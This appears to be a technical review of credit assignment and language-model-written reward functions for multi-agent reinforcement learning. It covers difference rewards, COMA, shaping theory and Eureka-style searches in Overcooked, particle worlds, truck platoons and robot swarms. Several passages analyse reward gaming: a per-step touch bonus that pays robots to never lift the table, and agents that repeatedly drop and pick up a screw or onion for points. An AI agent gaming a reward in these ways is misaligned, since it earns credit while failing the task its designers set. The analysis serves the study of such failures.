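*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) separates two kinds of credit assignment: working out which action produced a reward, and working out which agent produced it. Dense rewards help with the first, even for a single robot. The second is hard in a team of hundreds because the team reward changes mostly because of what others do, so each agent can learn little from it about its own actions. Rewarding agents only for what happens around them removes this noise but can make them work against each other.

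A *difference reward* gives each agent its own contribution:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is the situation and every agent's actions, and G is the team's performance. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so any action by agent i that raises D_i also raises G.

Devlin and colleagues tested this with 100 agents choosing among five sections of a beach. A section with x visitors is worth x × exp(−x/7), which peaks at 2.58 with seven visitors. An eighth visitor lowers the value to 2.55. A local reward would give that visitor 2.55 despite the slight drop, while a difference reward would give it −0.02. In the one-step version of the task, agents did poorly with local rewards, much better with the team reward, and better still with difference rewards.

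In the table example, "without A" can mean that A waits. The last column shows COMA, a related method, for a robot A that lifts half the time.

| A | B | Team reward | Difference reward for A | Difference reward for B | COMA for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Lifts | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Lifts | Waits | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Waits | Lifts | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

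A's expected difference reward for lifting is 9p − (1 − p), which is again 10p − 1. Difference rewards therefore make A's signal clearer but leave the threshold at 0.1, so two robots that rarely lift will still learn to wait.

COMA, from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), compares an agent's action with what it would do on average. It uses a *critic*, a network that estimates the return Q the team will collect. For agent i, it calculates

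advantage = Q(all actions) − average of Q over i's possible actions

The average uses agent i's own probabilities and holds everyone else's actions fixed. If B lifts, lifting is worth 8 for A and waiting is worth −1, with an average of 3.5. Lifting is 4.5 above that average and waiting is 4.5 below it.

The two methods score a one-sided attempt differently. When B lifts and A waits, the difference reward penalizes B for the wasted effort and gives A zero. COMA gives A −4.5, because A could have completed the lift. Over many attempts A learns the same thing from either method, because both score lifting 9 higher than waiting when B lifts. But someone reading the logged numbers could easily draw opposite conclusions from the two methods about who was at fault.

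In StarCraft combat tasks, COMA learned faster and ended with better results than other multi-agent methods of the same type. It averages over a list of separate actions, which suits a game better than robot joints with continuous positions. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) describes an alternative that compares the agent's action with a default one. Both methods depend on how accurately the critic estimates the results of actions the agent didn't take.

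The critic needs every agent's action as input, but only during training. Afterwards, each robot can run its own policy on its own observations. This arrangement is called *centralised training with decentralised execution*, and MAPPO uses it too. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that subtracting COMA's average doesn't bias learning, because the average doesn't depend on which action the agent picked.

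*Value decomposition* instead splits the team's estimated return into one value per agent. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. With either method, each agent can pick its own best action independently. Neither can represent the table game exactly if the robots choose at the same moment. In a sum, A's lifting must add the same amount whatever B does, but here it adds 9 if B lifts and −1 if B waits. In QMIX, A's best action must be the same whatever B does, but here A should lift only if B does. Both methods may still find the joint lift if the robots try it together often enough.

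All these methods divide a reward that someone has already written. Urgun and Gungor note that the methods don't discover the reward a team needs or repair a bad one.

### A bonus for touching the table

Suppose a language model adds a reward of 0.5 per step for each robot that touches the table, because a robot has to touch the table before lifting it. An episode lasts 100 steps but ends early if the robots lift the table. A robot that touches the table for all 100 steps receives 50, while a successful lift gives it only 9 after its own cost is subtracted. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the 50 to about 32, still far more than 9.

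Without discounting, and with k steps left, A's expected gain from lifting is

p × (10 − 0.5k) − 1

At the start, with k = 100, this is −40p − 1, which is negative for every p. A reliable partner made lifting worthwhile before the bonus but now makes it worse, because only a successful lift ends the bonuses. A loses 1 by trying if B never lifts, and 41 if B always lifts. Even if B always lifts, lifting is worthwhile for A only when fewer than 18 steps remain.

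Difference rewards would not fix this if the bonuses counted towards G, because they would also penalize A for the bonuses that B loses when the episode ends. Letting the episode continue after success would remove the conflict, as it does for the cube.

### Shaping when several agents learn

A contact term can also be written as a potential. The robot then gains about 0.5 once, when it touches the table, and loses it when it lets go or the episode ends. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such rewards leave a single agent's best policy unchanged, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to teams.

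Their proof holds every other agent's policy fixed and looks at agent i. For any sequence of events, the extra payments cancel as they do for a single learner, which leaves

shaped return of i = original return of i − Φ(first state)

Agent i loses the same amount whatever it does, so its best reply to the others is unchanged. The same argument applies to every agent, whether or not the others receive shaping, so the game keeps the same Nash equilibria. Devlin and colleagues report that the result also holds for potentials that change during learning, the subject of *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, as long as each shaping reward uses the potential a state had when the agent entered it. This would matter for a loop that revised its shaping during training.

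The equilibria stay the same, but shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the two agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in 72% of 100 runs. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to zero, and the agents settled on the safe route instead. They never settled on mismatched actions, because those aren't an equilibrium.

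A fourth set of agents received ordinary bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatch. The total reward for the mismatch was then 30 − 10 = 20, and the agents learned to produce it every time. Free-form reward code carries the same risk. Eureka and Text2Reward let the language model write any function of the state, so a reward term could create a new equilibrium in which the team fails but no agent gains by changing its behavior alone.

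The freedom also has an advantage, because potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria along with good ones. In the table game, it can't remove the outcome in which both robots wait. An ordinary bonus of 1.5 for lifting can, as long as each robot can collect it only once. The expected gain from lifting becomes 10p + 0.5, which is positive even if the partner never lifts, so both robots learn to lift. If they could collect the bonus more than once, each might lift its own end repeatedly without the other. A language model that writes rewards for teams has to find bonuses that remove bad equilibria and avoid ones that can be exploited like this, and the theorem doesn't help with either task.

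### What this does to the search

Eureka scores each candidate reward function from a single training run, so the score is noisy even with one robot. When team training has two equilibria, the same reward function can produce a team that always succeeds or one that never does. The following is inferred from Eureka's published procedure, not measured.

Suppose each of 16 candidate rewards leads the robots to lift the table in 30% of training runs. If each candidate gets one run, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.7%, so the search will almost certainly report a winner with a perfect score. New training runs with that reward will still fail 70% of the time. Eureka's five new runs for the final reward would probably reveal the problem, but by then the search would have built each round on winners chosen largely by luck.

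Repeated runs would help identify unreliable rewards. A reward that works 72% of the time, like the unshaped game above, has less than a 4% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. But ten runs per candidate would turn a search of 80 training runs into one of 800.

Reward reflection has a related weakness because a log of team totals can't distinguish between teams that fail for different reasons. Suppose the log shows a success rate of zero and a lifting penalty of 1 per episode. In one team that fits this log, robot A always lifts and robot B never does. In another, the robots take turns, each lifting every other episode. The first team needs a stronger incentive for B, while the second needs a way for both robots to lift at the same time. In either case, Eureka's advice for a success rate near zero is to rewrite the whole reward function.

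GPT-4 chooses which components to report, so it might write a separate term for each robot, but the prompt doesn't ask it to. For lifting the pot, an expert wrote separate terms for the distances to the two handles. In Urgun and Gungor's version of the loop, the language model writes a reward for each agent, and the feedback includes how evenly these rewards are spread.

### The argument that language will replace reward engineering

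The position paper *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, January 2026) treats the difficulties of training teams as a reason to use language models more. Its opening example is a team of robots that assemble furniture in a warehouse. After an engineer spends weeks on tuning, the robots learn to pick up and drop the same screw for points. Su and colleagues argue that hand-written numerical rewards are becoming obsolete for such teams, and that people will state objectives in ordinary language instead.

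Proponents of describing the objective in words give three main reasons. First, a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" covers handoffs, division of labour and recovery from mistakes, which a weighted sum of reward terms tends to leave out. Second, a language model can revise the objective as the agents' behaviour changes. Third, people who can't read a reward function can still check an objective written as a sentence.

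The paper describes two ways to use language in a team. In one, the language model writes reward code before training, and the agents then learn with a standard multi-agent algorithm. In the other, language models control the agents directly and coordinate by exchanging messages. Only the first extends Eureka, and its robots train on the coded reward rather than on a sentence describing the task. A sentence like "Both robots should lift the table together" is clear to a person and may be a better starting point, but the language model still has to engineer the reward, which includes deciding whether touching the table earns 0.5 per step or 0.5 once.

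Su and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "direct multi-agent demonstrations remain limited" and list assigning credit to individual agents as an open problem, even with language objectives. They also warn that frequent changes to the reward could destabilise learning. For the near future, they expect language models to draft rewards for engineers to refine, a much weaker claim than their title suggests. Their main evidence comes from Eureka, Text2Reward and CARD, and from language models trained on answers that a program can check, none of which involves robots that learn as a team.

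They also misdescribe CARD's Trajectory Preference Evaluation. They say that a language model judges whether behaviour matches the objective, and they present this as a way to refine rewards without training at each step. In the CARD paper, Sun and colleagues describe a calculation based on success labels that uses no language model, and a reward that passes still needs a training run. CARD is therefore not evidence that a language model can watch a team and adjust its objectives. A success label for the whole team also wouldn't show which member had failed.

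Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their position but report no results from them:

| Question | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Can language models match expert rewards for teams? | Joint manipulation, traffic junctions and resource sharing, with ten training runs per condition |
| Does one description carry over to new settings? | The same prompt for 2, 5 and 10 agents, then for warehouses, patrols, sensor networks and traffic |
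| Can revision keep up with change? | Two agents join a team of four during training, the goal shifts from speed to safety, or the physics changes |
| Does the work grow with the team? | Teams of 2 to 50 agents, trained with MAPPO, QMIX and separate PPO learners |
| Are sentences easier to check than code? | 60 participants predict behaviour, find faults and suggest corrections |

They estimate that each of the first four experiments would need 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours, and that the language model would cost less than $100 per experiment. The first experiment is the most direct test of whether Eureka's approach works for teams. It includes reward functions written by experts and compares single drafts with revised ones. The third would test the claim about non-stationarity, but mostly with changes from outside. The harder case is the table game, where only the other robot's policy changes.

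The last experiment has a flaw. Participants would read either about 20 lines of reward code or about two sentences of description, then be tested on how well they predict what the agents do. But the agents learn from the code. If it contains a contact bonus like the one above, a participant who reads only the description won't know about it and will expect the robots to lift the table.

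## Overcooked: a Eureka-style search for two agents

In March 2026, Urgun and Gungor applied a search like Eureka's to a game in which two agents cook together. A language model writes a reward function with a separate output for each agent, a pair of agents trains on it, and the search keeps the function whose pair earns the most from delivering soups. In all four kitchens, the resulting pairs delivered more soups than a pair trained on deliveries alone. But that baseline was easy to beat, and the study does not show whether giving each agent its own reward caused the gain.

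### The game

*Overcooked* is a commercial video game about running a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research on cooperation. Two cooks move around a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while it cooks, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. On every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

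Urgun and Gungor used four of the original layouts:

- **Cramped Room** is a small shared space where the cooks easily bump into each other.
- **Coordination Ring** has a single circular corridor. Cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a separate area. One is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup.
- **Forced Coordination** puts a counter between the cooks. One can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving counter, so neither can deliver a soup alone.

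The last layout illustrates why two learners are harder to train than one. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains that the first cook gets a reward signal only after the second has learned to use what it receives. But the second cook can't practise until the first passes it something, which rarely happens in random play.

### A separate reward for each cook

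During training, cook i receives

delivery reward + λ × shaping reward for cook i

Both cooks receive the same delivery reward, and λ is a fixed weight. The generated program computes the two shaping rewards from the state of the kitchen and the simulator's record of events. For example, it could reward one cook for passing an onion and the other for putting it in the pot. COMA and value decomposition divide an existing reward, whereas here the language model can decide how to reward each cook when it writes the code.

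Each program must pass validity checks before any training. It must return outputs in the right form, give the same output for the same input, keep its rewards within fixed limits and keep working if some information is missing. If a program crashes, the language model gets the error message and a limited number of attempts to fix it. The rule about missing information prevents crashes, but not silent failures like the bonuses that were never awarded in MiniGrid.

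For each valid reward program, the search trains a new pair of cooks from scratch with MAPPO, for 21 iterations at fixed settings. It then scores the pair on the delivery reward alone, so a program that rewards useless activity can rank first only if its pair still delivers more soup than the others.

For each kitchen, the language model writes four programs from the task description, then four more after seeing how the first four performed. The total of eight candidates is a tenth of the number in one Eureka search.

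### Three diagnostics

Eureka's reward reflection lists the terms of a reward but doesn't show how the reward affects different agents. Urgun and Gungor add three measurements to show this. The language model receives them before the second round, but the search doesn't use them to choose the winner.

*Payoff imbalance* compares the total shaping reward of each cook over an episode, S₁ and S₂:

|S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

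This value is 0 if both cooks' totals are equal and 1 if one cook gets everything. It addresses credit assignment between agents, since a cook who earns no shaping reward has little to learn from.

*Incentive alignment* is the correlation between the two cooks' shaping rewards from step to step:

corr(r₁, r₂)

Urgun and Gungor interpret a strongly positive value as a sign that the rewards reinforce each other, and a negative value as a possible sign of conflicting incentives.

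*Action coupling* measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's:

I(A₁; A₂) / √(H(A₁) × H(A₂))

H is the entropy of a cook's actions, which measures how varied they are, and I is the mutual information between the two cooks' actions. The result is 0 if the actions are independent and 1 if each cook's action fully determines the other's. It is meant to show whether the agents have learned to coordinate. For larger teams, all three formulas combine the values for every pair of agents.

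The following invented example shows what the formulas reward. In Forced Coordination, the first cook stands between the onions on its left and the shared counter on its right. The second stands between the counter on its left and a pot on its right. They repeat these four steps to fill the pot:

| Step | First cook | Its reward | Second cook | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interact: put onion on counter | 1 | Turn left | 0 |
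| 2 | Turn left | 0 | Interact: pick up onion | 0 |
| 3 | Interact: take new onion | 0 | Turn right | 0 |
| 4 | Turn right | 0 | Interact: put onion in pot | 3 |

Without discounting, the totals are 1 and 3, so the payoff imbalance is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The incentive alignment is −0.33, because the cooks never earn a reward on the same step. Each cook's actions have an entropy of 1.5 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit, so the action coupling is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

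These cooks work together perfectly, yet the alignment score suggests a conflict. Any handoff reward that credits each cook for its own part has this problem, because the parts happen at different times. Action coupling can also mislead, by being high when cooks coordinate badly. Two cooks who meet in a corridor and keep sidestepping the same way at the same moment, up and then down, would score 1.

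A more serious problem is that a program can get the best possible values on both measures without dividing the credit between the cooks. If it gives both cooks the same reward for every event, no matter who caused it, the imbalance is 0 and the alignment is 1, but the program has only added more events to the team reward. Urgun and Gungor report that alignment rose over the search in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where imbalance fell. They interpret this as better incentives, but the same trends would appear if the language model had started writing programs that reward both cooks alike. The winning programs would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't print them. It also doesn't name the language model.

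### Results and a misprint

The table shows the average delivery reward per episode:

| Kitchen | Deliveries only | Best of round 1 | Best of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

Each soup earns 20 points, so these scores should equal 20 times the number of deliveries, which the paper lists separately. They match exactly in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is the Coordination Ring baseline, where 0.15 deliveries would earn 3 points, but the listed score is 13. The paper describes the increase from 0.15 to 7.65 deliveries as nearly 12-fold, but it would be 51-fold. The increase in score from 13 to 153 is about 12-fold, so 0.15 should most likely be 0.65. The latest version of the paper still contains the mismatch.

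That baseline's reported standard deviation of 5 points can't be right either if it describes single episodes. Every episode's score is a multiple of 20, so an average of 13 requires a standard deviation of at least 9.5. The improvement in this kitchen is large whichever figure is wrong.

The episode length that Urgun and Gungor report, 200 steps, is also doubtful. Cramped Room has one pot and each soup takes 20 steps to cook, so 9.4 soups would occupy the pot for 188 steps. That leaves little more than one step per soup for adding three onions and taking the soup out. The scores would fit the 400-step episodes that Carroll and colleagues used, or a version with faster cooking. The pairs in the table can still be compared with each other if they all played by the same rules, but their scores are hard to compare with those from other studies.

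### An easy baseline

Researchers rarely train Overcooked agents on deliveries alone. Carroll and colleagues also rewarded each cook for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and picking up the soup, and reduced these rewards to zero over the course of training. According to *CooT* (2025), a later study of cooperation in the game, the delayed delivery reward often leads to poor performance when training is short. The comparison with the baseline in the table therefore shows only that some shaping helps, which was already known, and not that a language model's shaping is better than the usual kind.

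Chance could also account for part of the gain. The search picks the best of four trained pairs in each round, and Urgun and Gungor report the spread across evaluation episodes, not training seeds. Unlike Ma and colleagues with Eureka, they report no new training runs with the winning rewards. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could easily explain the last step in Cramped Room, from 180 to 188.

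They also did not run the search without the three diagnostics, or with all eight programs written in one round. The second round may have done better because of the diagnostics, because the language model saw which programs had scored well, or because one of the four extra attempts happened to be better.

### The follow-up with hand-made rewards

Seven months later, *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) supplied several of the missing comparisons. It gives the language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, much more freedom to investigate. The model can read the source code, write its own programs to analyse recorded games, and test drafts in up to two training runs per candidate. It uses three kitchens to develop one reward program for a whole family of tasks. New pairs of cooks then train with that program in two other kitchens.

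The baseline this time was the game's built-in shaping, which gives 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a needed dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Over ten training seeds, GARDEN's reward increased the delivery score by 58% in Forced Coordination and by 53% in Counter Circuit, where the cooks can save time by passing onions over a central counter. Both gains are well outside the margin of error across training seeds.

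This is much better evidence that generated rewards can beat hand-made ones for a team. But Urgun kept the built-in shaping at full strength throughout training, when it is usually reduced to zero. A three-onion soup earns 17 points in shaping before the 20 for delivery, so the baseline pairs still had a strong incentive to collect intermediate rewards at the end of training. Reducing those rewards might have narrowed the gap. The two test kitchens have also been public since 2019, so GPT-6.1 Sol may have known them from its training data even though they were hidden during the search.

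Urgun compared different kinds of feedback only in SMAX, a set of combat tasks modelled on StarCraft:

| Reward | Wins, 10 against 11 | Wins, 10 against 10 with random units | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 27.3% | 74.6% | None |
| Eureka-style reflection | 87.6% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Fixed training reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 18 |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 155 |

GARDEN did best, using the same number of candidates but nearly nine times as many calls. Each row for a generated reward comes from a single search, so another search could change the ranking. The fixed reports cover returns, losses and shaping statistics, which differ from the three diagnostics in the earlier study. Nobody has yet tested whether those diagnostics help.

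Two drafts from GARDEN's development better illustrate how a language model might assign credit between agents. In one kitchen, analysis of eight recorded games showed that the cooks never used the second pot. A new reward that included partly shared credit for production led them to use both, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve per game. In a combat task, the first draft penalised each unit for its own losses, and the team won 22 of 256 battles. The language model examined the recorded fights, found missed chances to fire, removed the individual penalties and kept a shared reward for preserving the team. With the revised draft, the team won 238. Because the language model changed several other terms at the same time, the result does not establish whether the individual penalties had made the units too cautious.

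### Cooks who meet for the first time

Both studies test each cook with the partner it trained with. Carroll and colleagues found that cooks trained together play very well with each other but much worse with a model of human play, and a study with 60 people showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In Asymmetric Advantages, the trained cooks used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the trained cook stood waiting for a soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, the trained cooks expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

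These are two of the kitchens in which Urgun and Gungor report large gains. A higher score there could mean the cooks have learned to cooperate better in general, or only that they have settled on a more efficient routine specific to the pair.

Generated rewards add another reason for partners to differ. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, paired Overcooked agents with partners that had the same delivery reward but had trained with different shaping. In one open kitchen, an existing method designed for unfamiliar partners scored 20.6. Combining ten such agents, all trained with the same shaping, raised the score to 67.4. Giving each of the ten a different shaping, with weights spread evenly over the possible range, raised it to 131.4. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the ten sets of weights, the score was 104.1, so the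 language model did worse here than a simple sampling rule.

A Eureka-style search could run a similar test without further training. It already trains up to eight pairs of cooks per kitchen on different rewards, so it could swap cooks between pairs and prefer rewards whose cooks also do well with partners they didn't train with.

### Learning while the partner changes

The search keeps each reward program fixed while a pair trains, so the agents don't have to adapt to changing rewards as well as a changing partner. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if a language model changes the reward weights during training, an algorithm that learns from stored experience mixes rewards calculated under different rules. The search relies on MAPPO to handle the changing partner.

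A well-chosen shaping reward could still make the problem easier. In Forced Coordination, the value of passing an onion depends on how well the second cook currently uses it. A reward for putting the onion on the counter stays the same however skilled the second cook is, so the first cook can learn its part before the second is ready. The first cook might also learn to collect this reward by repeatedly putting down and picking up the same onion, although selection by deliveries would tend to eliminate reward programs that allow this.

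The learning curves fit this explanation. Urgun and Gungor report that the baseline in Forced Coordination often earned nothing early in training, while the score with the best second-round reward rose steadily. But dense rewards also speed up learning for a single robot with no partner. The three diagnostics can't separate the two effects, because they measure a pair's behavior and score, not how one cook's learning affects the other's.

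One way to separate them would be to train a single policy to control both cooks, as Eureka does with two hands, using the same rewards, so that neither cook has a partner that learns separately. If the generated rewards helped this policy as much as they helped two separate learners, their main benefit would be more frequent feedback. If they helped the separate learners more, that would suggest they also make it easier to learn alongside a changing partner.

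## LERO, LAMARL and vehicle platoons: reward code for teams

Three systems from 2025 apply generated reward code to teams outside Overcooked. LERO trains two or three agents in a small simulated world, a framework called PCRD coordinates 100 trucks, and LAMARL trains a swarm of 30 robots. The Overcooked search changed only the reward, but LERO also changes what the agents observe, and LAMARL also gives its robots a ready-made policy to imitate. Better teamwork in LERO or LAMARL may therefore come from these additions rather than from a better reward.

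### LERO: rewards and observations

Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, had OpenAI's o3-mini write two functions. One is a reward that mixes an agent's own contribution with the team's result:

Rᵢ = αᵢ × individual reward + (1 − αᵢ) × team reward

The other function adds numbers to each agent's observation, such as its distance to a target. In each of four rounds, o3-mini writes three candidates, and a team trains briefly with each. The next round's prompt includes the code and scores of the best candidates.

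The two tasks come from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a two-dimensional world in which agents move between landmarks. In *simple spread*, three agents have to cover three landmarks, and a landmark counts only once no matter how many agents stand on it. In *simple reference*, each of two agents knows its partner's target landmark and has to guide the partner there.

The best individual reward for simple reference, in shortened form, is:

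```
reward = -2 * partner_to_target
if partner_to_target < 0.1:   reward += 15
elif partner_to_target < 0.2: reward += 8
elif partner_to_target < 0.3: reward += 4

if me_to_partner < 0.3:   reward += 3
elif me_to_partner < 0.5: reward += 1.5
else:                     reward -= 2

if partner_to_target < 0.1 and partner_speed < 0.05:
    reward += 5
```

An agent earns most of this reward for where its partner stands, which is a sensible way to give credit for good directions. The bonus for staying close to the partner is less sensible, because it can reward an agent for leaving its own target. Suppose the two targets are 1 unit apart and agents A and B stand still on them. Each earns 15 − 2 + 5 = 18. If A leaves its target and joins B, A's individual reward rises to 23, while B's falls to 1. With α at 0.5, A does better by staying only if the team reward drops by more than 5 when it leaves.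 It probably does, because the team reward includes a large bonus for having every agent on target at once.

### Which function helped

Wei and colleagues also ran the search with only one of the two functions. The table shows the share of landmarks covered for each of three learning algorithms.

| Generated parts | Spread, MAPPO | Spread, VDN | Spread, QMIX | Reference, MAPPO | Reference, VDN | Reference, QMIX |
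|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| Rewards | 32.0% | 36.6% | 34.6% | 24.0% | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Observations | 74.7% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 36.0% | Not given | 40.1% |
| Both | 74.7% | 58.0% | 48.0% | 36.0% | 83.0% | 40.1% |

Across the five complete columns, average coverage is 28% with neither function, 32% with generated rewards alone, 49% with generated observations alone and 51% with both. Most of LERO's gain in these cases therefore comes from the observations. Adding generated rewards to generated observations raised coverage in only one of the five, QMIX on simple spread, although the paper concludes that the two functions together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. These averages exclude the case with LERO's largest gain, from 23% to 83%, because one of its values is missing.

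Four of the results for observations alone match those of the full system to a tenth of a percentage point. Separately trained teams would rarely produce results that close, so both rows of the table may come from the same runs.

The added observations may also give agents information they were not supposed to have. In the paper's formula, they depend only on an agent's own observations, but the prompt asks for a function that reads all agents' observations. In the simple reference task, one generated function estimates the distance between the two agents, and a later one compares how far each is from its target. Both calculations seem to require data from both agents. If so, part of the gain comes from sharing observations, which separate robots would need a radio link to do.

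### One reward for 100 trucks

A platoon is a line of trucks that drive close behind one another to save fuel. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studies how trucks can meet up to form platoons, not how they steer once they have. Dixiao Wei, the first author, is not the Wei who led LERO. The paper came out in April 2025, and an IEEE journal published it in 2026.

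The simulator covers 41 cities in China's Yangtze River Delta. Each of the 100 trucks follows a fixed route and can adjust its speed, its waiting time in each city, or both, depending on the scenario. For example, trucks that leave a city together count as a platoon until they reach the next city. In three scenarios the goal is to drive as far as possible in platoons, and in the other three delays also lower the score.

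All the trucks share one reward function. In the paper's formulas they also share one policy, which each truck applies to its own observations. GPT-4o's reward code therefore doesn't need to divide credit among the trucks, a task QMIX handles during training.

The framework, PCRD, first asks GPT-4o questions about the simulator, such as when trucks form a platoon and which variables matter for the task. In a test with 600 reward functions per version, this step reduced the share that failed to run from 9.2% to 0.7%. GPT-4o then writes four reward functions. In each of four revision rounds, it rewrites the current best function in response to four separate prompts. The table shows how often each prompt produced the round's best revision across the six scenarios.

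| Revision prompt | Best in rounds 1 and 2 | Best in rounds 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a term and leave the rest alone | 0 | 4 |
| Simplify the terms | 4 | 2 |
| Change the weights | 3 | 6 |
| Start again from a different idea | 5 | 0 |

New ideas helped early in the search but never gave the best result later, when changing the weights worked best. The BIRD researchers saw a similar pattern with single robots. When Wei and colleagues replaced the four prompts with Eureka's revision prompt and kept the same starting rewards, the search did about as well in two scenarios and worse in the other four.

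### A filter for unstable training

PCRD also changes how the search picks a winner. Because the trucks all learn at once, their scores can swing widely, and a brief peak may say little about the reward. PCRD measures each fleet's score 100 times during training and keeps a candidate only if it passes three tests:

- The average of the last 40 scores is higher than the average of the first 20.
- The last 40 scores vary less than half as much as the first 20.
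- The overall trend is upward.

This filter is one of the few changes to Eureka's loop made because of non-stationarity, but it solves only part of the problem. PCRD still picks the passing candidate with the highest single score, which may be a lucky result. The second test would also fail on a sparse task, because a team that earns nothing in its first 20 evaluations has no early variation, so any later variation would disqualify the candidate even if the team had learned the task. This is less of a risk with 100 trucks, since some will form platoons by chance. The paper doesn't test the filter separately.

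The next table compares the best scores with those from a human-written reward.

| Trucks control | Goal | Eureka | PCRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Platoons | −6% | +13% |
| Speed | Platoons | −4% | −3% |
| Both | Platoons | −10% | +7% |
| Waiting | Platoons and little delay | +17% | +17% |
| Speed | Platoons and little delay | +1% | +15% |
| Both | Platoons and little delay | +9% | +21% |

PCRD's average gain over the human-written rewards is 11.6%. The paper reports 10%, largely because it divides most of the differences by PCRD's score instead of the human-written reward's score. Eureka generated 20 candidates, a quarter of its usual number. PCRD also generated 20, but its published algorithm retrains the current best candidate in every round, for a total of 24 training runs. The human-written rewards came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so they were at least designed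 for this problem.

The raw scores show that the reward is not the only obstacle. Trucks that control both speed and waiting can do anything that trucks controlling only waiting can do, so their best possible score can't be lower. Yet with PCRD's rewards they scored 11,904 on the platoon goal, compared with 17,314 for the waiting-only trucks. Scores also dropped with Eureka's rewards and the human-designed ones. More choices per truck evidently made the joint problem harder to learn, and none of the three reward designs made up for it.

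### LAMARL: a reward and a policy to imitate

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LAMARL*, trained 30 identical robots to spread out evenly inside a shape, such as a letter, without colliding. No robot has an assigned place, and each senses only its surroundings.

OpenAI's o1-preview writes the reward function once, without revising it after training. Each robot receives 1 if it is inside the shape, is not colliding with a neighbour and has no free space left to explore nearby, and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, so the early guidance comes from a second generated program, the *prior policy*, which adds up three forces that pull the robot towards the shape, push it away from its neighbours and match its velocity to theirs.

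The robots learn with MADDPG, a multi-agent algorithm for continuous actions. It normally adjusts the policy to maximise Q, the critic's estimate of the return. LAMARL instead maximises

Q − w × (a − a_prior)²

where a is the robot's action, a_prior is the action the three forces would produce, and w sets how closely the robot should imitate them. Zhu and colleagues also changed the critic so that it receives only one robot's observation and action, instead of everyone's. Together with the individual reward, this makes the problem look much like single-robot learning with moving obstacles. The prior policy may also reduce non-stationarity, because it keeps the neighbours' behaviour fairly predictable from the start, though the paper doesn't measure this.

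Across the 26 letters, the robots covered 58.4% of the shape on average. A carefully hand-designed controller covered 58.2%, and robots trained on a hand-written reward covered 56.3%. Round robots that don't overlap can cover at most about 79% of the area, so these results are closer to the maximum than they look.

The comparison with the hand-written reward doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only LAMARL's robots had a prior policy. Without it, training for the letter R took 1,360 episodes instead of 720, and the measure of unevenness rose from 0.11 to 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the hand-written reward. For L and T, robots without the prior policy still collided after 4,000 episodes. These results give no evidence that the generated reward is better than the hand-written one, and the prior policy clearly accounts for much of LAMARL's performance. Zhu and colleagues believe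 the three forces would not be enough by themselves, but they report no test of them without learning.

According to the abstract, the prior policy improves sample efficiency by 185.9%. That figure is the ratio of episodes without the prior policy to episodes with it, so training without it takes about 1.9 times as many episodes.

The system also needs a lot of human help. The prompt includes guiding questions and ready-made functions. With both, o1-preview produced a correct pair of programs in 68.5% of 200 attempts. Without the ready-made functions, the rate was 2.5%.

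Eight real robots then formed several shapes. In the photographs, LAMARL's formations look even and free of collisions, while the robots trained on the hand-written reward did worse on the R and T shapes. Zhu and colleagues report no measurements from these tests.

### Eureka on two-robot teams

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether Eureka's loop works for robot teams. It tests a nine-candidate version of Eureka on three tasks with two robots each. In Gate, two quadrupeds must pass through a narrow opening without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot holds the board steady while the other climbs to a platform. In Lift, two arms raise a pot and keep it level. The robots share one team reward and one policy but act on separate observations.

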